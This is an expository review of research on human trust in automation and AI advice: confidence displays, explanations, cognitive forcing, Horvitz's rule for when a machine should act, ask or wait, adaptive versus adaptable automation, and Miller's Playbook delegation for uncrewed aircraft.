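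| During use | Confidence displays, warnings and explanations | Updated reliability information helped pilots, but in another study showing the probability of each possible answer did not help users. |
| After use | Feedback on the person's or the system's results | Several studies found better calibration, but one found no effect. |

The review found 61 laboratory studies, 40 online studies and no field studies. Only two papers came from medicine, and few studies recruited experts.

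Most of the papers tested calibration by checking whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. People can pass that test and still trust both systems too much. Only 18 papers compared what people did with what they should ideally have done. Mehrotra and colleagues, who reviewed research from 2012 to June 2022, add that the field has no agreed definition of appropriate trust, which makes the results harder to compare.

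Reviews also differ on how much extra information helps. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reports several studies in which transparency helped operators accept right proposals, reject wrong ones and respond faster. But the summary of evidence in *AI Watchdog* (2026) concludes that telling people more about a questionable AI recommendation doesn't reliably reduce over-reliance. Differences in the displays probably explain part of the disagreement. Many of the operators in transparency studies could see the data the machine had used, whereas an explanation of AI advice may contain only the machine's argument for its answer.

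### Transparency and trust feedback

A series of experiments at the University of Western Australia tested both confidence and transparency. In the 2024 study, 131 students each decided which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 200 missions, with advice from a program called the Recommender. Its advice was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, a fuller display showed how the program had scored each vehicle on travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. About half the students also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these labels meant 90% and 60%.

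With the fuller display, students accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster and reported less workload. They did not reject more of the wrong advice, even though the display could reveal the mistake. For example, if the Recommender had overlooked rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph. The students had become more inclined to agree with the program in general. This is a serious limitation in high-criticality work, where accepting wrong advice often does more harm than rejecting correct advice.

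The confidence labels had no overall effect on any measure, although students clearly used them. When the label was "somewhat", students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and took longer to decide. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Students had only one task and up to 25 seconds for each mission, so they could examine the advice itself. The researchers suggest that showing confidence may help more when other tasks compete for attention, as it has in some studies of graded alarms.

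*Transparent systems, opaque results* found a similar contrast in a collision-prediction task. People followed the aid more and performed better when they were told beforehand which features of the problem it used, but displaying confidence estimates beside its advice brought no benefit.

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), an experiment from the Australian group, combined transparency with feedback on trust. When participants' trust was inappropriate, the system prompted them to take their time and check the display carefully. Transparency again improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust. The feedback neither improved accuracy nor made transparency more useful.

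The wording of the feedback may explain this, because a general warning to be careful doesn't identify which advice is wrong, and people who already think they are being careful may not know what to change. Okamura and Yamada had more success with cues that appeared when a person relied on the system while its accuracy was low or avoided it while its accuracy was high. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, people who received these cues outperformed those who saw the system's performance all the time.

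Transparency doesn't always make decisions more accurate. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two more studies of the vehicle task, in which a fuller display made decisions faster but no more accurate. The team's combined analysis of its work still found a gain in accuracy.

### When confidence points the wrong way

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when a machine's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles to solve, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on ten of them. On eight puzzles, the AI stated high confidence when it was right and low confidence when it was wrong, and people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven puzzles, the confidence was reversed, and accuracy rose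 by only 2 points. The AI stated medium confidence on the other five.

The 20-point gain probably overstates what a calibrated score can achieve. On those eight puzzles the label always pointed to the right decision, whereas advice with a calibrated score of 60% is wrong four times in ten. The puzzles also came in the same order for everyone, so some of the gain could come from differences in puzzle difficulty.

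Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed when confidence and correctness did not match, partly because they rated the advice as slightly more useful when the two did match. But everyone saw both kinds of puzzle mixed together. Across the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, the label matched the correctness of the advice eight times and failed to match it seven times, so it was almost useless as a guide. People who followed high-confidence advice and resisted low-confidence advice would produce much the same accuracy results. A better test would give each group a machine with one kind of confidence score and let people learn how far to trust it.

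Some researchers have altered the confidence scores that people see. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou showed in 2022 that overstating an AI's confidence could improve people's decisions, because people interpret probabilities imperfectly. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports better decisions after adjusting a calibrated model's scores using prospect theory, an account of how people distort probabilities. Overstating confidence might help people who underweight good advice, but in a cockpit it would also make wrong advice look safer. Pilots who discovered the adjustment would have good reason to doubt every number on the display.

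### Explanations for right and wrong answers

Explanations help an operator spot errors only if those for wrong answers are less convincing than those for right ones. Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time, and a doctor finds 90% of its explanations for right answers convincing. If she also finds 80% of its explanations for wrong answers convincing, a convincing explanation raises the chance that the answer is right from 90% to only 91%. If she finds just 20% of the explanations for wrong answers convincing, a convincing explanation raises the chance to 98%, and an unconvincing one lowers it from 90% to 53%.

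Explanations often make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations from a language model increased people's confidence in its answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw an AI's answer and then its explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8% before the explanation and 48.8% after it, while their average confidence rating rose from 3.61 to 3.81.

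In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were equally confident whichever explanation they saw, or if they saw none. Their confidence was slightly higher when the AI's certainty was high, at about 5.9 on a seven-point scale, against 5.6 when it was low. By contrast, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and that the quality of the explanation greatly altered its influence.

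In five studies with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations did reduce over-reliance, but only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task without help. This fits the rule for checking, because a useful explanation reduces the effort of a check or makes it more likely to find the error. For example, a program that draws a box around a suspected fracture lets the doctor look straight at that part of the scan, though the box doesn't help the doctor find a fracture the program has missed.

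### Thinking before accepting advice

Designers can also change when people see the advice. Cognitive forcing methods interrupt automatic acceptance, for example by making people commit to an answer first or by showing the advice only on request. The idea comes from safety-critical work, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" have the same purpose. According to *AI Watchdog*, these methods reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations when people make one-off decisions.

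*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which the methods that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome. Three methods for reducing over-reliance did not reduce bias in an experiment where 373 people used AI recommendations to judge psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They worked particularly badly for participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

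People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may also become more inclined to defend it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of initial confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer when it conflicted with the person's own. This is sensible if confident people are usually right, but if they overrate themselves, a method meant to reduce over-reliance could increase under-reliance.

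Making users decide before they see the advice takes extra time on every case but helps only when the advice is wrong. Suppose a doctor reads 200 scans a day with software that is wrong on ten, and normally accepts six of the ten errors. Deciding first adds 30 seconds per scan and cuts the accepted errors to four, so it takes 50 minutes to avoid each error. If the software reports low confidence on 40 scans that include eight of the ten errors, the hospital could make her decide first only on those. Avoiding each error would then take 12.5 minutes, assuming that deciding first prevents the same share of accepted errors. This would not help with the two errors the software makes with high confidence, so the hospital might also have her decide first on a random sample of high-confidence scans.

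An officer supervising an autopilot rarely has a separate decision to make before the machine acts, but procedures can create one. On the Royal Majesty, the officer could have plotted the Loran-C position before looking at the GPS, and would then have had to explain any difference.

### Too much to read

Reading a display takes time from other work, and operators often need the display most when they have the least time to read it. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision in the vehicle task. The shorter limit reduced accuracy and increased workload. A more transparent display improved accuracy overall, but it did not offset the effects of the shorter limit, since people with half the time can't make full use of the extra information.

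Extra information can also burden users. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people more of a model's workings made them worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, possibly because they had too much to take in. Displays of uncertainty increased workload in some but not all of the studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed.

People also stop noticing a permanent display. Okamura and Yamada found that participants kept over-relying on a system while a reliability indicator was in view, until an additional signal drew their attention to it. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, therefore built a program that predicts whether a person will give a task to the AI with and without seeing its confidence score. The program can leave the score out when showing it would do little to bring the person's reliance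 closer to the AI's chance of success.

The program was tested on 52 people who were reading distorted text with help from an AI. In an earlier group, omitting scores at random had made people worse at deciding when to use the AI. Omitting scores made little difference when the program chose which ones to leave out. But the program had learned from 151 other people doing the same task, and a nuclear plant or an airline would struggle to collect comparable data on rare emergencies.

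Letting operators ask for more detail has not yet improved accuracy, though it seems a simpler solution. In the two 2025 studies by Tatasciore and colleagues, people who could choose their display picked the fuller one on 41% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when the decision carried more risk. They were no more accurate than when the display was fixed.

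The current mode and the next action take only a few words to show, so a designer can keep them in view even in an emergency. Reasons take longer to read and are more useful before the work starts or after it ends. A pilot with five seconds to recognise a collision warning needs to know whether to climb or descend, and can find out afterwards why the system chose that manoeuvre.

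## Deciding whether the person or the machine takes the initiative

A machine that can display its next action can often carry it out too, so its designer has to decide when it should go ahead, ask first or wait for an instruction. Going ahead spares the operator a decision but may surprise her, while waiting leaves her in charge but gives her one more thing to think about, often when she is busiest.

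### A rule for acting, asking and waiting

In 1999 Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived a rule for this choice. The machine estimates the probability p that the user wants a particular action. It then compares the expected utility of acting with that of waiting, where expected utility is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Let A stand for acting, G for the user wanting the action, and ¬ for "not". The two expected utilities are:

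$$EU(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$EU(\neg A) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

Acting is the better choice once p passes the point p* at which the two are equal. An unwanted action loses u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G) compared with waiting; call this loss L_act. Failing to act when the user wanted it loses u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), or L_wait. Then:

$$p^* = \frac{L_{act}}{L_{act}+L_{wait}}$$

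The threshold for sounding an alarm has the same form.

In an invented example, acting rightly and waiting rightly each have a utility of 1, and waiting wrongly has a utility of 0.4, so L_wait is 0.6. If acting wrongly has a utility of 0, L_act is 1 and the threshold is 1/1.6, or 0.63. If acting wrongly has a utility of −9, L_act is 10 and the threshold rises to 10/10.6, or 0.94. If the probability that acting is right is 80%, the machine should act in the first case and wait in the second. Horvitz kept his utilities between 0 and 1, but utilities outside that range also work because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses.

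A third option is to ask the user, which is usually less harmful than taking an unwanted action but not as good as acting when she wants the action. When asking has its own utilities, it is usually the best choice for a middle range of p. The table below continues the example with two kinds of question. An easy question is worth 0.9 if the user wants the action and 0.8 if she doesn't. A disruptive question, which reaches her while she is busy, is worth 0.6 if she wants the action and 0.5 if she doesn't.

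| | Wrong action worth 0 | Wrong action worth −9 |
|---|---|---|
| No means of asking | Act above 63% | Act above 94% |
| Easy question | Ask from 29%, act above 89% | Ask from 29%, act above 99% |
| Disruptive question | Never ask, act above 63% | Ask from 71%, act above 96% |

When questions are disruptive and mistakes are minor, the machine should guess what the operator wants. When mistakes are serious, it should still interrupt a busy operator to ask, but only if it is at least 71% sure that she wants the action.

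Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an assistant for email and calendars. It read each message the user opened and estimated how likely they were to want to schedule something. The initial training set was about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it could not determine the day, it showed the likely week. It also waited longer before offering help with long messages, because Horvitz had found that people wanted more time to read these. If the user ignored a question, LookOut displayed an apology and disappeared.

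A wrong guess by LookOut wasted a few seconds of the user's time, and Horvitz did not report whether people scheduled meetings any better with it. The rule needs more care in a cockpit. It defines p as the probability that the user wants the action, but a pilot may want to climb when climbing would cause a collision. In high-criticality work, p has to be the probability that the action is right. The estimate must also be calibrated. With a wrong action worth −9, a machine that estimates p at 95% will act. If actions with that estimate are right only 85% of the time, acting has an expected utility of −0.50, compared with 0.49 for waiting.

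The utilities also change with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for the machine to act. A delay does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. An operator in an emergency is both concentrating and in a hurry, so a designer cannot assume that emergencies always call for more initiative from the machine or always for less.

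### Adaptive and adaptable automation

Either the person or the machine can also take the initiative in reassigning whole tasks. In adaptive automation, the system changes how the work is divided, for example by taking over the steering when the operator seems overloaded. In adaptable automation, the operator makes the change.

An adaptive system needs something to trigger the change. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues review the main candidates in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. The examples in the table are invented.

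| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Events | The autopilot engages when a second aircraft comes near. | The event may occur when the operator is coping well. |
| Performance | The autopilot engages after the pilot has drifted off course. | The system needs a great deal of data on how operators normally perform. |
| A model of the operator | The autopilot engages when the pilot's combined tasks should exceed her capacity. | The model may not fit this pilot on this day. |
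| Physiological signs | The autopilot engages when heart or brain signals suggest overload. | The signals are noisy and differ between people. |

A person supervising automation may think hard for a long time without touching a control, which leaves no performance to measure. Physiological signs have an advantage here because the heart and brain give a continuous signal.

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combines 35 experiments and reports that adaptive automation brought the largest gains when triggered by the operator's state, and the smallest and least consistent gains when triggered by performance. This ranking is weak evidence because Johnson does not list the experiments and gives only approximate effect sizes. Johnson also counts switching by the user as a kind of adaptive automation, which blurs the comparison that matters most here, between switching by the user and switching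 by the machine.

Performance triggers could plausibly do badly because operators can feel reprimanded when a machine takes a task away just after they have made a mistake. In experiments by Sauer and colleagues that Johnson describes, people sometimes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety when the automation stepped in because of their performance than when an event triggered it or they made the change themselves.

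Specialists have also changed their minds about who should decide. In 2012 Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues suggested that a system that rebalances the workload automatically might be more effective. Ten years later Gloria Calhoun argued for adaptable automation, partly because people may stop accepting or following a system that changes unpredictably. *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025) reports that her review found about ten times as many publications on adaptive automation as on adaptable automation. The number of publications is therefore a misleading guide to which approach works better.

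### The effort of choosing

Bailey and colleagues tested the two approaches in a pair of experiments for NASA, each with 36 students in the final analysis. The students tracked a moving target, managed fuel and watched gauges for failures that the automation had missed. Only the tracking task could switch between manual and automatic control.

In the first experiment, scalp electrodes measured each student's engagement as the ratio of faster brain waves to slower ones. The system updated this measure every two seconds and switched the tracking between manual and automatic to keep engagement steady. In the second experiment, students pressed the space bar whenever they wanted ten seconds of automatic tracking.

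Each experiment also had a control group, in which every student received the same schedule of switches as a student in the main group but had no influence over it. Any difference between the groups therefore could not come from the amount of automation.

| What switched the tracking | Workload (0–100) | Fuel error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own brain signals | 58.6 | 160 |
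| Another student's brain signals | 63.3 | 146 |
| The student's own button presses | 73.5 | 183 |
| Another student's button presses | 60.5 | 128 |

Students who pressed the button reported significantly more workload than their controls and managed the fuel significantly worse. Bailey and colleagues attribute this to the extra task of using the button well, which required students to keep judging their own performance and decide when they needed help.

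The brain-signal group also reported 20% less workload than the button group, but their performance did not differ significantly. This is weak support for reading people's brain signals, because students whose tracking followed somebody else's signals did about as well as those whose tracking followed their own, with no significant difference in workload or in any of the three tasks. The three groups who had no decision to make all reported workloads of around 60, so the lower workload seems to have come from not having to choose, regardless of what made the choice instead.

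The exception was a test of memory for extra gauges around the screen. Among students whose attitudes suggested they were prone to complacency, those whose own brain signals set the schedule did better than those on a borrowed schedule. The result is interesting, but this subgroup had perhaps nine people in each condition.

The button may have been part of the problem, because each press automated the tracking for only ten seconds, and a student who wanted a minute of help had to press it six times. Most students kept the tracking on automatic for only about 7% of the session. Those who pressed the button more often tracked worse, and Bailey and colleagues take this as a sign that pressing it distracted them. But people who find tracking difficult have more reason to press the button, so the poor tracking may have led to the presses. A switch that stayed on until the operator turned it off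 would have been a fairer test of adaptable automation.

### Suggesting a change or imposing it

If deciding when to change the division of work is a burden for the person, the machine could choose the moment and then propose the change. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003) compared proposing such changes with imposing them. Forty novices did a simulated air traffic control task while also watching a gauge. Their success with the gauge indicated how busy they were and determined when the computer would propose or impose a change.

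Clamann expected that having to accept suggestions would hurt performance when the automation was helping with analysis and decisions, because people would already be thinking hard. He found no sign of this. While the automation was on, people controlled traffic better if the computer had suggested the automation than if it had imposed it. But people who can refuse a suggestion may accept it only when automation suits them, so the suggested and imposed periods may not have been comparable. The result supports giving people a choice, but it does not show that they would do equally well if they had to accept automation at bad moments.

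*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, November 2025) reports the most detailed comparison so far, in which 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours used a desktop simulation in four ten-minute sessions. They did four tasks at once, much the same as those in the earlier study of 17 aviators: tracking, fuel, radio calls and warning lights. Automation could take over any of the four with slightly more skill than a novice.

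Vogl and colleagues considered physiological signals too unreliable to control the switching, so they used a model that calculated workload from the tasks on the screen. When the estimated workload crossed a threshold in the voluntary sessions, a switch changed colour to suggest automating a particular task, and the aviator decided whether to do it. In the forced sessions, the system instead made the change itself, and the aviator could not reverse it. In half of the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds the system was using.

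The figures below are averages across the two displays, calculated from the published results for each condition.

| | Forced | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension of the situation (0–1) | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Perception of the current state (0–1) | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Score on the radio task (out of 100) | 44 | 69 |
| Share of gaze on the fuel task while it was automated | 26% | 13% |
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 62 | 61 |
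| Self-rated trust in the system's performance (1–7) | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The gains in comprehension and radio work were very large, with partial eta squared (the share of the variation that an effect explains after setting the other effects aside) of 0.63 and 0.65, respectively. Unlike the students with the space bar, the aviators did not have a higher workload when they decided for themselves. But they were slightly but significantly worse at reporting the current state of the screen, such as which warning lights were on, possibly because considering each suggestion took some of their attention away from the screen.

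The comprehension result is probably too favourable to voluntary switching. One question was which tasks had been automated during the previous round. Someone who had just operated the switch would find that easier to answer, whether or not he understood the rest of the situation any better.

Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary switching improved trust, with an overall effect size of 0.34. Most of this effect comes from where the aviators looked. Their ratings of trust hardly differed, and the only individual measure to reach significance was the time they spent looking at the fuel task while it was automated. Vogl and colleagues interpret less watching as better calibrated trust. But the automation was right only about 80% of the time, and a complacent operator would also watch it less. Distinguishing calibrated trust from complacency would have required evidence of whether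 the aviators still noticed the automation's mistakes.

Forced switching in this experiment was also unusually severe, because aviators could not take a task back. A system that acts first but accepts an immediate override might have done much better. The experiment therefore cannot separate the value of consenting to a change from the value of being able to undo it.

### Did the fuller display add to the workload?

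Vogl and colleagues' most surprising conclusion is that the extra panel increased workload, with an effect size of 0.35. They recommend that aircraft normally hide such information during demanding work. The workload finding would conflict with the Australian experiments in which fuller displays reduced workload.

The averages in their table suggest the opposite. To build an overall workload measure, they reversed the signs of the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload. With the signs changed back, the averages show that the aviators coordinated their tasks better with the panel (about 0.80 against 0.63) and scored slightly higher on the warning lights (67 against 65). The panel had a significant effect only on these two measures. Self-rated workload was nearly the same with and without it.

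The awareness results have a similar problem. Vogl and colleagues say that aviators anticipated events better without the panel, but the average scores in the table are 0.63 with it and 0.29 without it. Comprehension was indeed better without the panel, at 0.78 against 0.70. Unless the table is wrong, the study gives no good reason to hide the panel. Apart from the radio score, the results on voluntary switching do not depend on this reversal. For the radio score, the summary text and the table are both consistent with a benefit.

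### Sharing a robot's controls

Factory workers often have too little to do, whereas the aviators had too much, so the balance between the two approaches may be different. In *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, 27 people each assembled four gearboxes with a robot arm. For six people, the robot slowed down as they came closer and stopped at 25 centimetres. Another 11 could choose among three speeds, and ten worked with a robot that always ran at the middle speed, 65% of the maximum.

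| | Robot adjusted its speed | Person set the speed | Fixed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per gearbox (seconds) | 320 | 381 | 446 |
| Absorption in the work | 8.5 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Perceived demands of the task | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The speed advantage comes largely from the design, since the fixed robot was never allowed to go faster than 65%. The demand ratings are more informative. People who set the speed themselves found the work more demanding than those with the fixed robot, which agrees with the space-bar experiment. But they changed the speed only about once on average, and their rating fell from 3.1 to 1.7 by the fourth gearbox, so much of the burden may have come from learning when to use the buttons. They also felt significantly more autonomy than those with the fixed robot, and a little extra to think about may be welcome in a dull job. The automatic group had only six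 people, so these results cannot settle which approach a factory should choose.

*Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which twenty people guided a simulated rescue robot through a damaged building to find a victim. They could steer the robot with a joypad or click on a destination and let it find its own way. For half of them, only the operator could switch between these modes, while for the other half the robot could switch too.

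The robot decided whether to switch control by comparing its actual movement with the movement a planning program predicted for ideal conditions. A large gap suggested that whoever was in control was having trouble. In each run, the operator was deliberately given the extra task of comparing rotated shapes on another screen for 30 seconds, and false readings were added to the robot's laser scanner for another 30 seconds. Every change of mode triggered a sound like an airliner's autopilot disconnecting, a spoken message and a notice on the screen.

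Trust and understanding grew over five runs, especially among the people who shared the authority to switch. This is encouraging, because a robot that takes control could easily have had the opposite effect. But the runs were identical, so people were also getting to know the building and the task, and each group had only ten people.

In a real rescue, an operator who stops to look at something under the rubble can set off a movement-based trigger just as one who is stuck can. To tell the two apart, the robot would need other evidence of what the operator was doing, or would have to ask.

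Leaving every change of control mode to the operator has a weakness too. Chiou and colleagues cite work by Desai and colleagues in which operators stopped using a robot's autonomous mode when it became unreliable, then took longer to return to it once it was reliable again. A robot that can propose a change of mode could shorten that delay.

### The machine proposes, the person consents

A common compromise, which fits most of these results, is for the machine to choose the moment and the person to approve the change. The students with the space bar had to monitor their own performance, whereas Clamann's novices and the Army aviators only had to answer a suggestion. On this reading, deciding when to seek help is the burden, while approving a specific change when prompted takes little effort and tells the operator what is about to happen. The compromise also fits the earlier study, in which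 the 17 Army aviators accepted more prompts when their workload was high.

No experiment described here compared, on the same task, automation that operators start themselves, automation that the machine suggests and automation that the machine imposes. The studies differed in their tasks, participants and controls, and any of these differences could explain why choosing was a burden in one study and not in another. A good test would give the same operators all three kinds of automation, with an equally easy way to undo each.

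Consent is also worth less if the operator gives it without thinking. In the earlier example, an easy question was worth asking once the machine was 29% sure the operator wanted the action, assuming she would always refuse an unwanted one. If she approves one unwanted action in ten, and each such approval is worth −9, the value of asking in those cases falls from 0.8 to about −0.2, and the machine should wait until it is 70% sure before asking. A machine that makes many poor proposals should make fewer, especially because people who have approved a long run of good ones are likely to stop checking.

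Designers must also decide what happens if the operator does not answer. LookOut treated silence as refusal, which is sensible for a calendar, while a machine at level six of the ten-level scale treats it as consent. Silence is ambiguous in an emergency, because an operator who is too busy to answer may be the one who most needs help. The threshold p* can settle the default. If the operator has not answered, the machine should act if its estimate still exceeds p*, and otherwise do nothing. This works only if the estimate takes the silence into account. A machine meant to intervene seconds before a collision has no time to ask.

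Frequent proposals from the machine can become as tiresome as a button that must be pressed again every ten seconds. An operator can avoid many of them by agreeing in advance to a whole plan and its limits, which is a form of delegation.

### Who starts a lane change

UN Regulation 171, which covers partial driving automation, applies the same distinction to manoeuvres. In a driver-confirmed lane change, the car proposes the move and the driver approves it. In a system-initiated one, the car begins without waiting for approval, and the driver must supervise and step in if necessary.

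Horvitz's rule shows why it is attractive to have the driver confirm a lane change. Staying behind a slow lorry wastes a few seconds, while moving into the path of another car can kill. If a wrong lane change is 10,000 times as harmful as the delay, the car should change lanes on its own only when it estimates a probability above 99.99% that the move is right. Few drivers could judge from experience whether a car meets that standard, since they would see thousands of good lane changes for each bad one.

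Asking the driver to confirm a lane change improves on a system-initiated one only if the driver checks for something the car may have missed. Looking in the mirror and over the shoulder provides separate evidence about the next lane, but pressing a button because the car suggested it does not. After a few hundred good suggestions, the driver may press the button without looking, and the car may be unable to detect this unless it also monitors where the driver is looking. A system-initiated lane change does not assume that the driver has checked, but the driver must notice any mistake after the move has begun, with less time to correct it.

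## Delegation within agreed limits

An operator who approves every lane change makes many small decisions. She can make fewer by giving the machine a larger task and setting limits on how the machine does it. Miller and Parasuraman proposed this kind of delegation as an alternative to fixing the level of automation during design.

The idea of a "play" comes from team sports. When an American football quarterback calls a "Hail Mary", his teammates run far down the field and he throws a long pass. The call doesn't specify where each player runs, but they all know what counts as a Hail Mary. For a machine, a "play" is likewise a named goal with a bounded set of methods for reaching it. The operator can call the play and leave the rest to the machine, or add conditions. Since she decides each time how much to hand over, delegation is a form of adaptable automation.

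### How Playbook works

Miller's play-calling software is called Playbook. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) describes a prototype for planning the missions of uncrewed combat aircraft. At the time, each uncrewed aircraft flying over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five people to control it, but DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted one person to control five or more aircraft.

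The prototype depends on a shared task model, a hierarchy of tasks that the operator and the software both use. In a simplified example, a ground attack must include a flight in, an attack on the target and a flight out. It may also include suppressing the enemy's air defences, for which the model lists three methods. An instruction passes through the system in five steps:

1. The operator picks a task from the model and fills in details such as the target.
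2. A planner checks whether the aircraft can do it with the fuel, time and equipment available. If the target is too far away, the planner reports the problem.
3. The planner fills in the missing steps without changing anything the operator specified, and the operator can review the result.
4. During the flight, an event handler adjusts the plan from moment to moment.
5. Ordinary control software moves the flaps, throttle and sensors.

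An operator could plan a mission against an airfield with as few as five selections. She could also make choices much lower in the hierarchy, such as the formation or the waypoints, but planning everything would be pointless. Miller and colleagues give the example of a plan that sets the flaps to 3.17 degrees at a particular hundredth of a second. Nobody can know that the aircraft will need that setting until just before it does. The plan an operator approves therefore always has gaps, which the software fills in later.

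A diagram of the design labels the planner's output "provably correct plans". Any such proof can cover only what the task model contains. If the model has no entry for a crowd gathering under the flight path, a plan to fly over the crowd can still be provably correct.

### One survey at three levels of detail

*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) describes a play called "Overfly", in which an aircraft takes off, flies to a target and photographs it. The operator can command the whole play, command its parts one at a time, or send the aircraft from waypoint to waypoint.

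Suppose she wants a photograph of a bridge after a flood and has four aircraft, each of which can fly at three altitudes along five routes. That gives 60 possible plans. One of the routes passes low over a school, which she would not accept.

| Instruction | Inputs | Plans still possible | Plans that cross the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfly the bridge | 2 | 60 | 12 |
| Overfly the bridge with this aircraft at this altitude | 4 | 5 | 1 |
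| The same, with all eight waypoints entered by hand | 12 | 1 | 0, if she notices the school |
| Overfly the bridge, but avoid the school | 3 | 48 | 0 |

The first three rows show that more inputs take more of her time and leave less doubt about what the aircraft will do. But the second instruction rules out 55 plans without making the survey any safer, because one in five of the remaining plans still crosses the school. The prohibition in the last row takes one extra input and removes the danger, although it leaves the machine with 48 plans to choose from. An operator short of time should therefore use it to set limits that exclude harmful plans, even if those limits leave the machine many options.

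She can prohibit the route only if she has thought of the school. Entering waypoints by hand makes her look at the ground along the whole route, where she may notice the school. An operator who calls the play in two inputs has no such reason to study the map. A planner that displays its chosen route before take-off gives her another chance to notice the school, if she looks at the route.

### Goals, plans and policies

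The wording of an instruction also determines what the machine should do when things go wrong. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction, which the table applies to the bridge.

| Kind | Example | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get a clear picture of the bridge. | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't. |
| Plan | Fly the Overfly play. | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it can't. |
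| Prohibition | Do not cross the school. | Avoid it, or report that it can't. |
| Requirement | Use the aircraft with the infrared camera. | Comply, or report that it can't. |
| Policy | A sharp picture matters more than a quick one. | Choose whatever scores best under the policy. |

If fog covers the bridge, an aircraft given only a plan can complete it by photographing the fog and flying home. An aircraft given a goal would have to wait, try another sensor or report failure. Goals suit operators who care about the result and trust the machine's methods. In high-criticality work, a goal usually needs prohibitions as well, because letting the machine use any available means can be dangerous.

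A policy is useful when the operator has to give instructions long before she knows the circumstances. Miller and his colleagues built a policy-based system for military communications, in which commanders assigned values to different outcomes and the software shared out network capacity accordingly. But someone must choose the values in advance, and while a badly chosen waypoint spoils one flight, a small error in the values can affect many later decisions.

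### What delegation does for trust

In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller (2014) argues that delegation makes trust more accurate because it forces the operator to state the goals she trusts the machine to help her achieve. He describes delegation as a contract under which she won't blame a subordinate who stays within the agreed limits. If the result disappoints her, she can find out whether the machine received the instruction, whether it interpreted the terms as she did, and whether it was capable of the task.

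Suppose three of ten surveys produce bad pictures. In two, the aircraft flew too high, at an altitude the operator had left open. In the third, it photographed the wrong bridge. An operator who looks only at the pictures will think the machine succeeds seven times in ten. If she compares each survey with her instructions, she will see that it did what she asked nine times in ten and that she needs to specify the altitude. The comparison can also count against the machine, because an aircraft that crosses the school has broken the contract even if it returns with a perfect picture.

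Delegation also helps determine which messages justify an interruption. Miller's example is a senior anaesthetist who supervises several colleagues. She reviews their plans at the start and gets periodic updates, but they interrupt her at once if something departs substantially from the plan. Without an agreed plan, a machine has no comparable standard for deciding what the operator would want to know.

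### The rules nobody states

Miller then raises a serious objection to his own argument. Delegation is quick only because people share a large stock of rules and priorities, which he calls the "backplane", and don't need to state them. For example, a football captain does not tell his players to leave their guns at home, and the rule book doesn't usually mention guns either. An operator who had to state every rule would be writing a program.

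People also use this shared background when a plan breaks down. A quarterback who cannot throw the planned long pass may run with the ball because he knows the team wants to gain ground. A machine given only the definition of the play has no basis for improvising like this.

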